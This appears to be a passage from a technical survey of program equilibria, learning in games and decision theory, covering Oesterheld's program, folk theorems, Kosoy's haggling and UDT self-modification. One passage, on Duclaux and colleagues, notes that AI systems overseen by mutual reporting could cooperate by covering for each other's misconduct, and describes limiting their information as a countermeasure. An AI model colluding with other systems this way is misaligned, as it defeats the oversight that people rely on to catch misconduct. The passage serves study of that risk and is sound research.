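Oesterheld published a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chance that the chain of simulations reaches an nth simulation is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start,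 so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

If Bob submits a program that always defects, he gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so he averages

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is less than 3 when ε is below 1/2. A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose it defects with a small probability d. It gains 2 each time it defects against a cooperator, or about 2d on average. Alice's program sees a defection in its simulation with probability (1 − ε)d, and when it copies this, Bob's program loses 3. Occasional defection therefore pays if 2d is greater than 3(1 − ε)d, which means ε is above 1/3. With these payoffs, then, the two programs are in equilibrium as long as ε is no higher than 1/3.

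The table shows how much each program earns on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma against four opponents.

| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten version of itself | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 − ε |

Players can cooperate even if they choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. Two programmers who have never met therefore have a reasonable chance of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also helps that the game has an obvious outcome to aim for.

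### Almost any split can be an equilibrium

Game theorists had found something similar in repeated games. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. With the payoffs used here, a player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Defecting brings no net gain if each round matters at least half as much to the player as the one before.

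The same kind of threat can enforce many other arrangements. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs in equilibrium. The main condition is that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. With two players, this floor is the maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that the theorem allows very good outcomes but leaves the players to choose among a vast number of equilibria.

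Programs can achieve the same thing in a single round. A generalised CliqueBot contains a plan for both players. It plays its part if the opponent's program contains the same plan, and otherwise plays whatever holds the opponent to the maximin payoff. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs of this kind, but only for plans in which the players randomise independently. This restriction is severe in Chicken, where drivers who randomise independently and get equal payoffs can average at most 1/26 each, compared with 2 if they use a shared coin.

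Kalai and colleagues removed this restriction. Each player commits to a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback moves. If the plans match, the two numbers are added, and the part after the decimal point serves as a lottery draw. Under the coin plan in Chicken, Alice goes straight if the draw is below 1/2, and Bob goes straight if it is 1/2 or more. As long as Alice picks her number at random, every draw is equally likely whatever number Bob picks, so he can't rig it.

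A driver in Chicken can guarantee at least −1 by swerving, so any feasible plan that gives both drivers at least −1 can be an equilibrium. These plans include the shared coin, "Alice always goes straight", "Bob always goes straight" and every lottery between the last two. They also include the pointless plan of swerving together 99% of the time and crashing the other 1%, which gives each driver exactly −1.

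In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1. Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. If Alice is the second player, she averages 3.8 and Bob averages 1.8. Bob has no reason to switch to another program, because Alice's program would then always defect and he would get at most 1. Alice could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would give her about 4.33 and Bob 1.

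Transparency thus makes cooperation possible without determining how the players divide the gains. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob have nothing to bargain over, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Once they can read each other's programs, they can choose from a range of deals. If Alice's program accepts only the deal that gives her 3.8, and Bob's accepts only the deal that gives him 3.8, the programs don't match and both players get 1. In Chicken, the strongest punishment is to go straight, so the same disagreement leads to a crash.

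Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably agree on a contract if they could talk first. That seems right if both mainly want to close the deal, but the talk is itself bargaining, and each has a reason to hold out for a better contract. Proof-based programs have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any other game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but give no insight into how to solve it.

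Being updateless doesn't help Alice choose a program, because she already has to choose it before she sees Bob's. Suppose she is deciding between a program that accepts only equal cooperation and one that accepts only the deal that gives her 3.8. If she thinks Bob will write a program for her favourite deal with probability p, and for equal cooperation otherwise, she should hold out for her favourite when

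3.8p + (1 − p) > 3(1 − p) + p, which means p > 5/12.

Bob's choice likewise depends on his beliefs about her. If he can predict that she will accept only her favourite deal, his best reply is to write a matching program, since 1.8 is better than 1. The commitment race therefore still exists, but now between the people who write the programs, although programs that can renegotiate would reduce the loss from a mismatch.

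Private information doesn't narrow the choice of equilibrium either. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton let players make both their moves and their disclosures depend on each other's commitments. They prove another folk theorem, in which the equilibria include every outcome that is efficient given the players' combined information. If a player doesn't cooperate, the others punish that player and withhold their private information.

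### What simulation can't enforce

One might hope that more realistic programs would support fewer equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines which equilibria programs can sustain if they can run each other but cannot read each other's code or prove anything about it.

Oesterheld's original program may never finish when there are three players. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the number of simulations tends to grow faster than the random stops can end them. With ε at 1%, the process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing. In the improved version, each program first draws a random depth and then runs the others at smaller depths, so the process has to end. The programs also need to store their results. Otherwise, they repeat the same simulations so often that their average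 running time is infinite.

If the programs all have access to the same random numbers, the improved version gives the full folk theorem, except for outcomes that leave someone exactly at the floor. It doesn't without shared random numbers, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, she gets 14, unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The second pirate is in the same position if the first and third cooperate.

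Suppose the pirates agree to keep to 10 each. A program can defect only when its depth is large, and another program can detect this only if its own depth is larger still. Take the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose it defects at that depth and beyond. Threatening to defect in return doesn't deter her, since getting 14 three quarters of the time is already worth 10.5 on average, which is more than 10. To deter her with the lawyer, the second pirate's program has to reach a greater depth at least three quarters of the time. But then the second pirate can defect in the same way, and to deter him, the first pirate's program has to reach a still greater depth that often. This contradicts the choice of the starting depth as the greatest her program reaches that often, so one of them must gain by defecting.

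This argument applies to every program that uses the others' code only by running it, as long as no program deliberately runs forever to punish the others. Some programs of this kind can still do better than the ones that draw a depth. For example, in one game the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. One program for the first player simulates the second player once and sends the money if the simulated player returns $4. Against this program, a second player who keeps everything a quarter of the time receives the money 75% of the time and averages $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always returning $4. If the program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, the same strategy earns him only about $1.69, and he does best by always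 returning $4.

When players lack shared random numbers, limiting them to simulation narrows the set of equilibria but doesn't help them bargain. It removes outcomes where nobody can detect cheating reliably enough, regardless of how fair those outcomes are. For the pirates, it rules out the equal split of all 30 pieces and gives them no way to choose among the remaining outcomes.

### Learning to respond to each other

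Instead of asking which equilibria exist, one can ask which ones learning agents reach. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with adjustable numbers, much as a neural network has adjustable weights. In their simplest model each player i chooses a number θi, and cooperates with probability

σ(θi + γθj),

where θj is the other player's number, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The coupling γ measures how strongly one player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

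Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, a player's payoff falls by 1.5 per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and rises by 3.5 per unit increase in the other's. When a player raises its own probability, the other's rises γ times as much. The player therefore starts to move towards cooperation if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, which means γ is above 3/7, and towards defection if γ is lower. In simulations of four standard games, Todorov and colleagues found that the switch happened very close to the predicted value of γ.

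This narrows down what the players learn, but not the set of equilibria. The formula gives only the direction in which the players first move, so a separate test must check that neither could gain by deviating from where they end up. The researchers also chose the coupling themselves. When neural networks had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate. Since the players in these games are symmetrical and start from the same kind of position, the results don't show how two players with different ideas of a fair split would settle on one.

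### Strategies in plain English

Glass's open-strategy dictator game replaces source code with ordinary language. Each strategy is a short document describing how to treat other players. In each round one player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and determines what the dictator's strategy would do. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, so a player gains about five times as much utility from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

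Glass ran a tournament with nine strategies, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the interpreter, and had two later models judge the same strategies as a check. A strategy called Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, scored highest. Always sharing and always taking were both weakly dominated, meaning that for each one, some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Ruling these two out leaves only strategies whose choice depends on the other player.

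The remaining strategies differ in how they treat players who share with everybody. One, Cooperation coalition, takes from these unconditional sharers because they support selfish players. Another, Chivalry, treats every player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from it in return. Each norm can support its own family of equilibria, and which family does better depends on who else is in the population.

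Mirror's rule, "share if they would share", doesn't determine what happens when two Mirrors meet. They could both share or both take, just like the two players who promise to match each other. The language model that interpreted the strategies in the tournament treated them as sharing, which is a sensible reading, but nothing in the strategies requires it. The game also avoids the hardest part of bargaining, because sharing always means an equal split. A strategy can refuse to share, but it can't propose 60% for itself.

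### Seeing only part of the other's program

Full access to source code is the extreme case. An agent might only be able to ask another agent questions, or might know only which company made it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program the opponent has submitted. This reduces to the full program game if the probabilities always identify the right program, and to the original game if they are the same whatever the opponent submits, since a program then learns nothing from them.

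In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency let the players sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation under replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. So evolution can favour the more cooperative equilibria that transparency makes possible.

Duclaux and colleagues don't regard mutual cooperation as good in every setting. Some methods for overseeing AI systems rely on one system reporting another's misconduct, and there, cooperating means covering for each other. A designer who wants to prevent this can give the systems less information about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hiding all of it leaves only one equilibrium, but that equilibrium is mutual defection.

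Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when the programs can read each other, because the players can submit programs that ignore what they read. In Chicken, if Alice's program always goes straight, Bob cannot do better than submitting one that always swerves, however well the programs can read each other.

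## Agents that learn what to expect from each other

In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', but a player can only choose its own part if it knows which equilibrium the others are playing. Bob's best reply is to swerve if Alice always goes straight, but he can't tell from the payoffs that she does. He could learn this by reading her program or from experience. If two drivers meet many times, each can watch the other and respond, and they may settle into an equilibrium that neither chose beforehand.

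Vanessa Kosoy thinks decision theorists went wrong by leaving learning out. In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she complained that they take a model of the world as given and ask how to act on it, although a kind of model means little without a way of learning models of that kind. A reinforcement learner favours actions that have earned more reward. If it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that foresees each choice, it ends up taking one box because those rounds earn more money. Kosoy believes her own kind of learner would also refuse XOR blackmail. Counterfactual mugging is harder, because no observation can teach an agent how Omega responds to choices the agent would have made in a different world. She was least sure about cooperation between agents that reason alike, and thought researchers should first solve an older problem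 about learning in games.

### A grain of truth

Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game forever. Each has a list of strategies the other might be using, with a probability for each. After every round they update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and they always play a best reply to their current beliefs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each gives some positive probability (a "grain of truth") to the strategy the other is actually using, they learn to predict each other and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If Bob's actual strategy isn't on Alice's list, she may never learn to predict him.

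It is hard to make each player's list of the other's possible strategies long enough. Alice's list has to include Bob's real strategy, which is his best reply to his beliefs about her, and his list has to include her best reply to her beliefs about him. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The list contains strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. It also contains the strategy that defects only after the other player has. If Alice is patient and expects Bob to start defecting in round 10, her best reply is to start in round 9, and that strategy is on the list too. The players therefore either cooperate forever or eventually start defecting and never stop.

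Adding tit for tat to the list ruins this. After both players have defected, a single act of cooperation would get an opponent who plays tit for tat to cooperate again. A patient player may therefore want to try it, but no strategy on the longer list cooperates at that point.

Adding the missing strategy may lead to an endless series of further additions, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. When Bob adds Alice's new strategy to his list, his beliefs change, and his best reply may change too. Alice then has to add that reply to her list, which may change her own best reply, and so on. Listing every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability. The list has to contain, from the start, the best replies to beliefs about that same list.

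### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a list by giving every agent access to a reflective oracle. A program can query this oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. That given program may query the oracle too, so the oracle has to answer questions about the effects of its own answers.

The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. A definite "yes" or "no" would be false. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where random answers are allowed. For programs that never finish, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities consistently.

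The class of strategies that programs can compute with the help of one such oracle includes a weighted mixture of all its members and a best reply to that mixture. The agents can therefore hold beliefs about the whole class while belonging to it, as the grain of truth requires. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used this to prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come close to equilibrium play, which the 2016 paper had not quite established.

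They also had to explain how this is possible, given several earlier proofs that such learning must fail. One concerns matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both players choose at random, but a rational player randomises only when both moves look exactly equally good, and a tiny random change to the payoffs makes an exact tie almost impossible. In the new construction, arbitrary changes of this kind can't occur, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value.

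When the players don't know the rules of the game, Bayesian reasoning can fail even with a grain of truth. An agent that suspects an action might ruin it forever will avoid that action and never learn whether the suspicion was right. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If every player does this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1.

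These results are proved, but no computer can run a reflective oracle. A program can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. It matters more for bargaining that all the players consult the same oracle. Suppose Alice's program asks whether Bob's goes straight with a probability above 5/104, and swerves if the oracle answers "yes" and goes straight if it answers "no". Bob's program does the same with the names reversed. The oracle can answer "yes" to Alice and "no" to Bob, so that she swerves, he goes straight, and both answers are correct. It can equally well do the reverse, or answer "no" to each of them with probability 5/104. These are the three equilibria of Chicken, so whoever supplies the oracle chooses between them before either driver has learned anything.

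Without this help from the oracle, the drivers' priors would determine which equilibrium they approach. The convergence theorem guarantees that play approaches some equilibrium of the repeated game. In repeated Chicken, the equilibria include Alice always going straight, Bob always going straight, and the two taking turns.

### Games that agents play only in thought

Two AI systems that meet only once have no shared history to learn from, but Abram Demski argues that all games are iterated games in logical time. Before Alice meets Bob, she can work out what happens in smaller versions of their game, perhaps with simpler players who have less time to think. She can learn from these cases much as she would from earlier rounds. Bob can study the same cases, and if players like Alice give way in all of them, he will expect her to give way in the real game too.

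In the exchange with Kosoy, Demski said that an agent based on logical induction generalises from any sufficiently similar situation "within logic", including situations it has never been in. This makes it possible to use methods from the theory of repeated games. Demski mentions a strategy modelled on Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise changes it. The strategy learns to respond optimally to an environment without other agents, and it reaches Pareto-efficient outcomes with others that use it. However, it learns slowly, and opponents can exploit it to some extent. It also needs a definite sequence of past rounds, which an agent that draws on imagined cases doesn't have, and Demski didn't know how to extend the result to such an agent.

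Even if he could, the folk theorem would apply to these games as well. Treating a single Prisoner's Dilemma as one round of a long series makes cooperation possible, but it also allows all the lopsided equilibria of repeated games. Alice might learn from imagined rounds which of these to expect, but only if Bob imagines similar rounds and draws the same lesson. Repetition also does less to support cooperation when players can foresee the last round. No later rounds deter them from defecting in that one, so they have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning tends to apply to each earlier round. A real game that two agents reach after thinking through many smaller ones closely resembles a last round.

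Kosoy and Demski disagreed about how much to expect of learning agents. In 2019 Kosoy thought it more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium than a Pareto-efficient outcome, though she allowed that efficient outcomes might be overwhelmingly likely in repeated games. Demski didn't think it unreasonable to expect efficiency from agents that use the same algorithm. Kosoy replied that this depends on what counts as the same algorithm and on what such an agent gives up when it plays against other agents.

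### Haggling down from the best outcome

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents don't need a full description of their opponent, because their hypotheses describe only part of the world. This makes the grain of truth less of an obstacle. At first, though, the guarantees were weak. An agent could learn the rules of the game and secure its maximin payoff, but in Chicken that is only −1. By 2023 Kosoy had an idea for getting efficient outcomes, which she called infra-Bayesian haggling.

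Haggling aims higher. As Kosoy describes it in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, it works as follows:

1. Each agent starts with its most optimistic hypothesis and tries to get the best payoff the game allows.
2. If that fails, it moves on to a slightly less optimistic hypothesis and so lowers its demand.
3. This continues until some group of agents can guarantee all its members what they are now asking for. The group then fixes its strategy.
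4. The remaining agents keep lowering their demands until another group forms among them, and so on. A group can consist of a single agent.

Kosoy compares this to proof-based UDT, except that the haggling agent tests its hypotheses through experience instead of searching for proofs. She assumes the agents know the rules of the game beforehand, or learn them much faster than they learn about each other.

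In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' payoffs depend on how fast each lowers its demand. Alice and Bob both start by demanding 5. If they lower their demands at the same steady rate, the demands first become compatible at 3 each, and both agents cooperate. If Bob lowers his twice as fast, they settle when Alice demands about 3.57 and Bob about 2.14, so he always cooperates and she sometimes defects. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

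| Bob lowers his demand | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| as fast as Alice | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| twice as fast | 3.57, 2.14 | 3, 1 |
| five times as fast | 4.23, 1.15 | 4, 0 |
| ten times as fast | 1, 1 | 4.45, −0.45 |

An agent can gain by lowering its demand slowly, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma being too slow prevents a deal. If Bob lowers his demand more than six times as fast as Alice lowers hers, his reaches 1 before any deal is possible. He can guarantee himself 1 by always defecting, so he commits to that strategy, and Alice can then do no better than defect too. In Chicken, Alice faces no such penalty, because Bob swerves once he has given up on a deal, and she gets 5.

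Kosoy's claims about two agents fit this pattern. Each agent always ends up with at least its maximin payoff. If the game has a single efficient outcome, as the stag hunt does, the agents find it. If they take about the same time to come down from their best payoff to their maximin payoff, the outcome is efficient, and if the game is also symmetric and the agents are very similar, they share equally. In Chicken they can do this without a coin by taking turns, with one going straight on odd rounds and the other on even rounds. Agents that are too dissimilar can end up in mutual defection.

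With three or more players, the outcome can be inefficient even if the agents are identical, because different groups can form and chance may decide which one does. Kosoy applies this to the population puzzle, in which three agents are randomly paired for a Prisoner's Dilemma. If two of them cooperate and the third defects, the defector gets 5. Each cooperator meets the other half the time and averages 1.5, which is still better than the 1 it would get if everyone defected. So if two agents lower their demands together and the third is very slow to do so, the pair can settle for cooperating with everyone while the third keeps its 5. All three cooperate if they are identical, but they may all defect if they concede on very different timescales.

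These were conjectures when Kosoy described them. She had not written out a full proof or found the general conditions under which a learning algorithm haggles in this way, though she knew of some algorithms that do. The usual guarantee in her theory, a limit on how much the agent loses while learning, isn't enough to ensure haggling. She first claimed that haggling agents always reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, but withdrew the claim when Wei Dai asked her to go through an example. Dai found the corrected account plausible, if the mathematics works out.

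The claims also cover only the behavior that the agents eventually settle into. A driver who is still demanding 5 presumably goes straight, so two such drivers would crash repeatedly, losing 100 each time, before their demands became compatible. Kosoy hopes to extend the idea to games that happen only once by letting the agents haggle in thought, which would avoid the real crashes.

Even then, the split would depend on how fast each agent concedes, so agents that disagreed about what is fair would now disagree about how fast to concede. An agent's speed depends on its prior, which determines how many hypotheses it has to reject at each level, and on how much it cares about the future. In the earlier bargaining problem, Alice's Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent 6.67, while Bob's Nash rule gives her 5 and him 10. If both lower their demands steadily from 10, at rates that would bring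 them to 0 at the same time, they meet at 6.67 each. To get the Nash split, Bob would have to keep demanding 10 until Alice had lowered her demand to 5.

Kosoy also considers agents that learn which haggling style to use, through a slower process that runs on top of the first. Choosing a style is then like playing a form of Chicken, where haggling hard means going straight, haggling softly means swerving, and the best symmetric outcome is for both to swerve. She expects two identical hagglers to settle on being soft, and an agent that is harder than its opponent in the slow process to tend to be harder in the fast one too. Two agents that learn their style by a method closer to CDT might sometimes crash because both haggle hard. She wasn't sure what would happen if one of those agents met a haggler.

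Kosoy suggests that reasonable priors, though subjective, may all belong to a single class in which any two differ by at most a constant factor. A constant factor matters little to a lone learner with a long future, but it could matter a good deal to two bargainers if it made one concede half as fast as the other.

### Agents that predict themselves

The learners described so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they are learning about. Meulemans and colleagues instead study "embedded" agents, whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what others will do. If Alice thinks Bob may be running the same program, deciding to cooperate raises her estimate of the chance that he will cooperate too. She reasons as EDT recommends, but she has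 learned how similar Bob is to her instead of taking it as given.

One of their examples is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and assumes that if it isn't, the other's strategy is drawn independently from some list. Although they don't know it, the agents have the same prior and the same program, so they always make the same move.

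At first they both defect. Each round of matching moves counts in favour of the copy hypothesis, because unrelated strategies would match only by coincidence. Let m be the prior probability that a strategy from the list defects in every round so far. The probability that both agents do so is m if they are copies and m² if their strategies are independent, so the odds in favour of a copy are α to (1 − α)m. In this example, the agents switch permanently to cooperation once a copy is more likely than not.

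This happens eventually if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is now the prior probability of a strategy that would keep defecting forever. If m is 5%, the threshold is just under 4.8%. Agents whose α starts above the threshold end up cooperating, and agents whose α starts below it defect forever. In both cases, the agents never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be high because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, with a description only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

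That argument is reasonable for two copies of one AI system. It is much weaker for systems from different companies, and in this example a single round with different moves would permanently rule out the copy hypothesis. Similarity also helps less in Chicken. If two such agents always make the same move, they can learn to swerve, which gives them 0 each, but they can never take turns swerving and get 2.

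The general theorem is that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent did something else. For ordinary Bayesian players in a repeated game this hardly matters, because some Nash equilibrium always produces the same play. Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample showing that this isn't always true for embedded agents. They also prove, using reflective oracles or a similar device of their own, that agents with a suitably broad prior can satisfy the grain of truth. Their stronger theorem is that play also approaches an equilibrium that takes account of how similar the agents really are, but it assumes that all the players have the same prior over universes. This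 excludes agents with different priors, which are the ones that have trouble bargaining.

### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

An agent that can rewrite its own code might use what it learns to become a different kind of agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an updateless agent would not want to do this. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

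In a fair world, where an agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. For any such policy, another produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits, then act as the altered robot would have acted. The two policies are equally good, and UDT 1.1 considers both because it compares all policies.

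Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust its later self. UDT 1.0 does have to, because it chooses one action at a time. But it may also fail to coordinate with itself, like the two copies that had to choose differently between A and B. To prove that UDT 1.0 won't modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise. They also assume that each modification changes only one response, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this last ability to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

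A realistic agent is also unsure about the results of its own reasoning. For that case they offer only conjectures, but they do give an example of how such an agent should treat evidence. Omega runs a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, and first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them, and pay only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. So an updateless agent can learn from evidence like any other agent, except when someone's treatment of it depends on what it would have done with different evidence, and a capable opponent is likely to create that situation.

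The fairness assumption is also less safe among capable opponents than it looks. Suppose Bob can check whether Alice has welded her steering wheel in place but can't otherwise tell what she intends. He will then swerve if she has welded it, but perhaps not if she hasn't, even if she would have driven the same way in both cases. Alice's payoff therefore depends on more than how she drives, which gives her a reason to weld the wheel.

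Where the assumption does hold, an agent's satisfaction with its own decision rule is little evidence of how well it will do with others. The theorem is about whether Alice would rather be a different agent, given a fixed prior about Bob. The two drivers who crashed because each was 99% sure of what the other would do could both pass this test, since neither expected to gain by changing.

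## Why no decision theory does best against every opponent

No decision theory can do at least as well as every rival against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give a one-line proof. For any program X that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against that opponent, X gets at most 1 and any other program gets at least 3. The economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning had published similar results in the early 1990s. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that FDT works equally well with one agent or many, which can't be true if it means that no rival ever does better against any opponent.

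This opponent reacts to which program it faces, not to what that program does, so Yudkowsky and Soares would call the game unfair. But the difficulty remains among modal agents, programs such as FairBot and PrudentBot that act only on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. For any two modal agents that ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector.

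WaitFairBot causes a similar problem, though it isn't designed to harm its opponents. It is a variant of FairBot, but other programs need axioms much stronger than Peano arithmetic to prove that it will cooperate. Any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to reach mutual cooperation with a version of WaitFairBot that requires strong enough axioms, although both would earn more by cooperating.

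Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, which don't include TrollBot. They couldn't make this precise, and they left open whether some weaker standard of optimality would work.

### Opponents who aim for different equilibria

Ordinary opponents cause the same problem in Chicken. Slepnev said in the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player is best depends on who else exists. Another commenter's argument for this was that if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which opponent you face.

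A player who can see the opponent's move can respond to it, but Alice still gets into difficulty when some opponents respond to her policy and others don't. Stubborn Bob goes straight whatever she does. Calculating Bob reads her policy and goes straight only if she would give way. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

| Alice's policy | Stubborn Bob | Calculating Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve if he goes straight | −1 | −1 |
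| Go straight regardless | −100 | 5 |
| Swerve only for a driver who would go straight whatever her policy | −1 | 5 |

The last policy is the best of the three against both Bobs, but to follow it Alice has to see how Bob decides, not just what he does. A Bob who expects this policy also has a reason to make himself stubborn beforehand.

Demski agreed that no strategy works regardless of the opponent, but thought this was the wrong thing to worry about. A lone agent in an uncertain world also has no strategy that is best in every possible world, but it does have one that is best given its beliefs, which Demski finds fairly satisfying. Game theory offers nothing comparable, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in. Slepnev replied that game theory applies however players reason, even to side-blotched lizards, which have three mating strategies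 and may not reason at all. He sees it as an upper bound on what any decision theory can achieve. The argument from several equilibria supports Slepnev's claim about the bound, but it doesn't count against Demski's aim, since a strategy that is best given one's beliefs about opponents needn't beat every rival.

### The rock

Kosoy's comparison of an ideal theory with a rock doesn't depend on either player reading the other's policy. In Chicken, two copies of the theory can average at most 2 each, because their payoffs must be equal and add up to at most 4, but the rock gets 5 if the theory swerves.

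Refusing to swerve doesn't help, because a theory that ever goes straight against the rock does worse against it than a program that always swerves. For example, going straight 1% of the time averages −1.99, while always swerving gets −1. But a theory that always swerves for the rock does worse against a copy of itself than the rock would. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* makes the same argument for its own game, the one with the $9 rock.

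The essay argues against the hope that an updateless agent never has to regret its theory, because it can always imitate whatever does better. An agent that imitates the rock may not get the $9, since only a natural rock is sure to get it.

In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai replied to Kosoy that a rock is not a decision theory, so its success doesn't raise the same puzzle. A reader of the essay on rocks added that a rock has no preferences and gains nothing by winning, and that calling it more rational is like calling it rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because that ticket won. These are reasonable points about the word "rational", but defenders of FDT can't rely on them too heavily, because their own main complaint about CDT is that its followers end up poorer. The argument also works without a rock. A driver who cares about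 the payoffs, but whose program always goes straight because of some accident, also gets 5 where the ideal theory gets 2.

Another defence was that the game is unfair, because the opponent gives way to rocks but not to agents who copy them. The essay's author answered that if playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents. Calling LDT the best theory for fair problems would then mean ranking it first in a contest for fair agents, which its own agents don't qualify for.

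Whether the game is unfair depends on how the theory treats stubborn opponents. If an agent following the theory swerves for anyone it expects to go straight, only the opponent's behaviour matters and the game is fair, but anyone who can commit to going straight can bully the agent. If the agent's choice also depends on why the opponent is going straight, the agent is harder to bully, but it responds differently to two drivers who behave identically, which is the kind of unfairness Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to exclude.

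### Natural and strategic stubbornness

One way to tell natural stubbornness from strategic stubbornness is to ask whether a driver would still go straight if nobody ever swerved for stubborn drivers. If he would, his stubbornness is natural, and Alice gains nothing by crashing into him. If he wouldn't, it is strategic, and a known policy of crashing into drivers like him would have prevented it.

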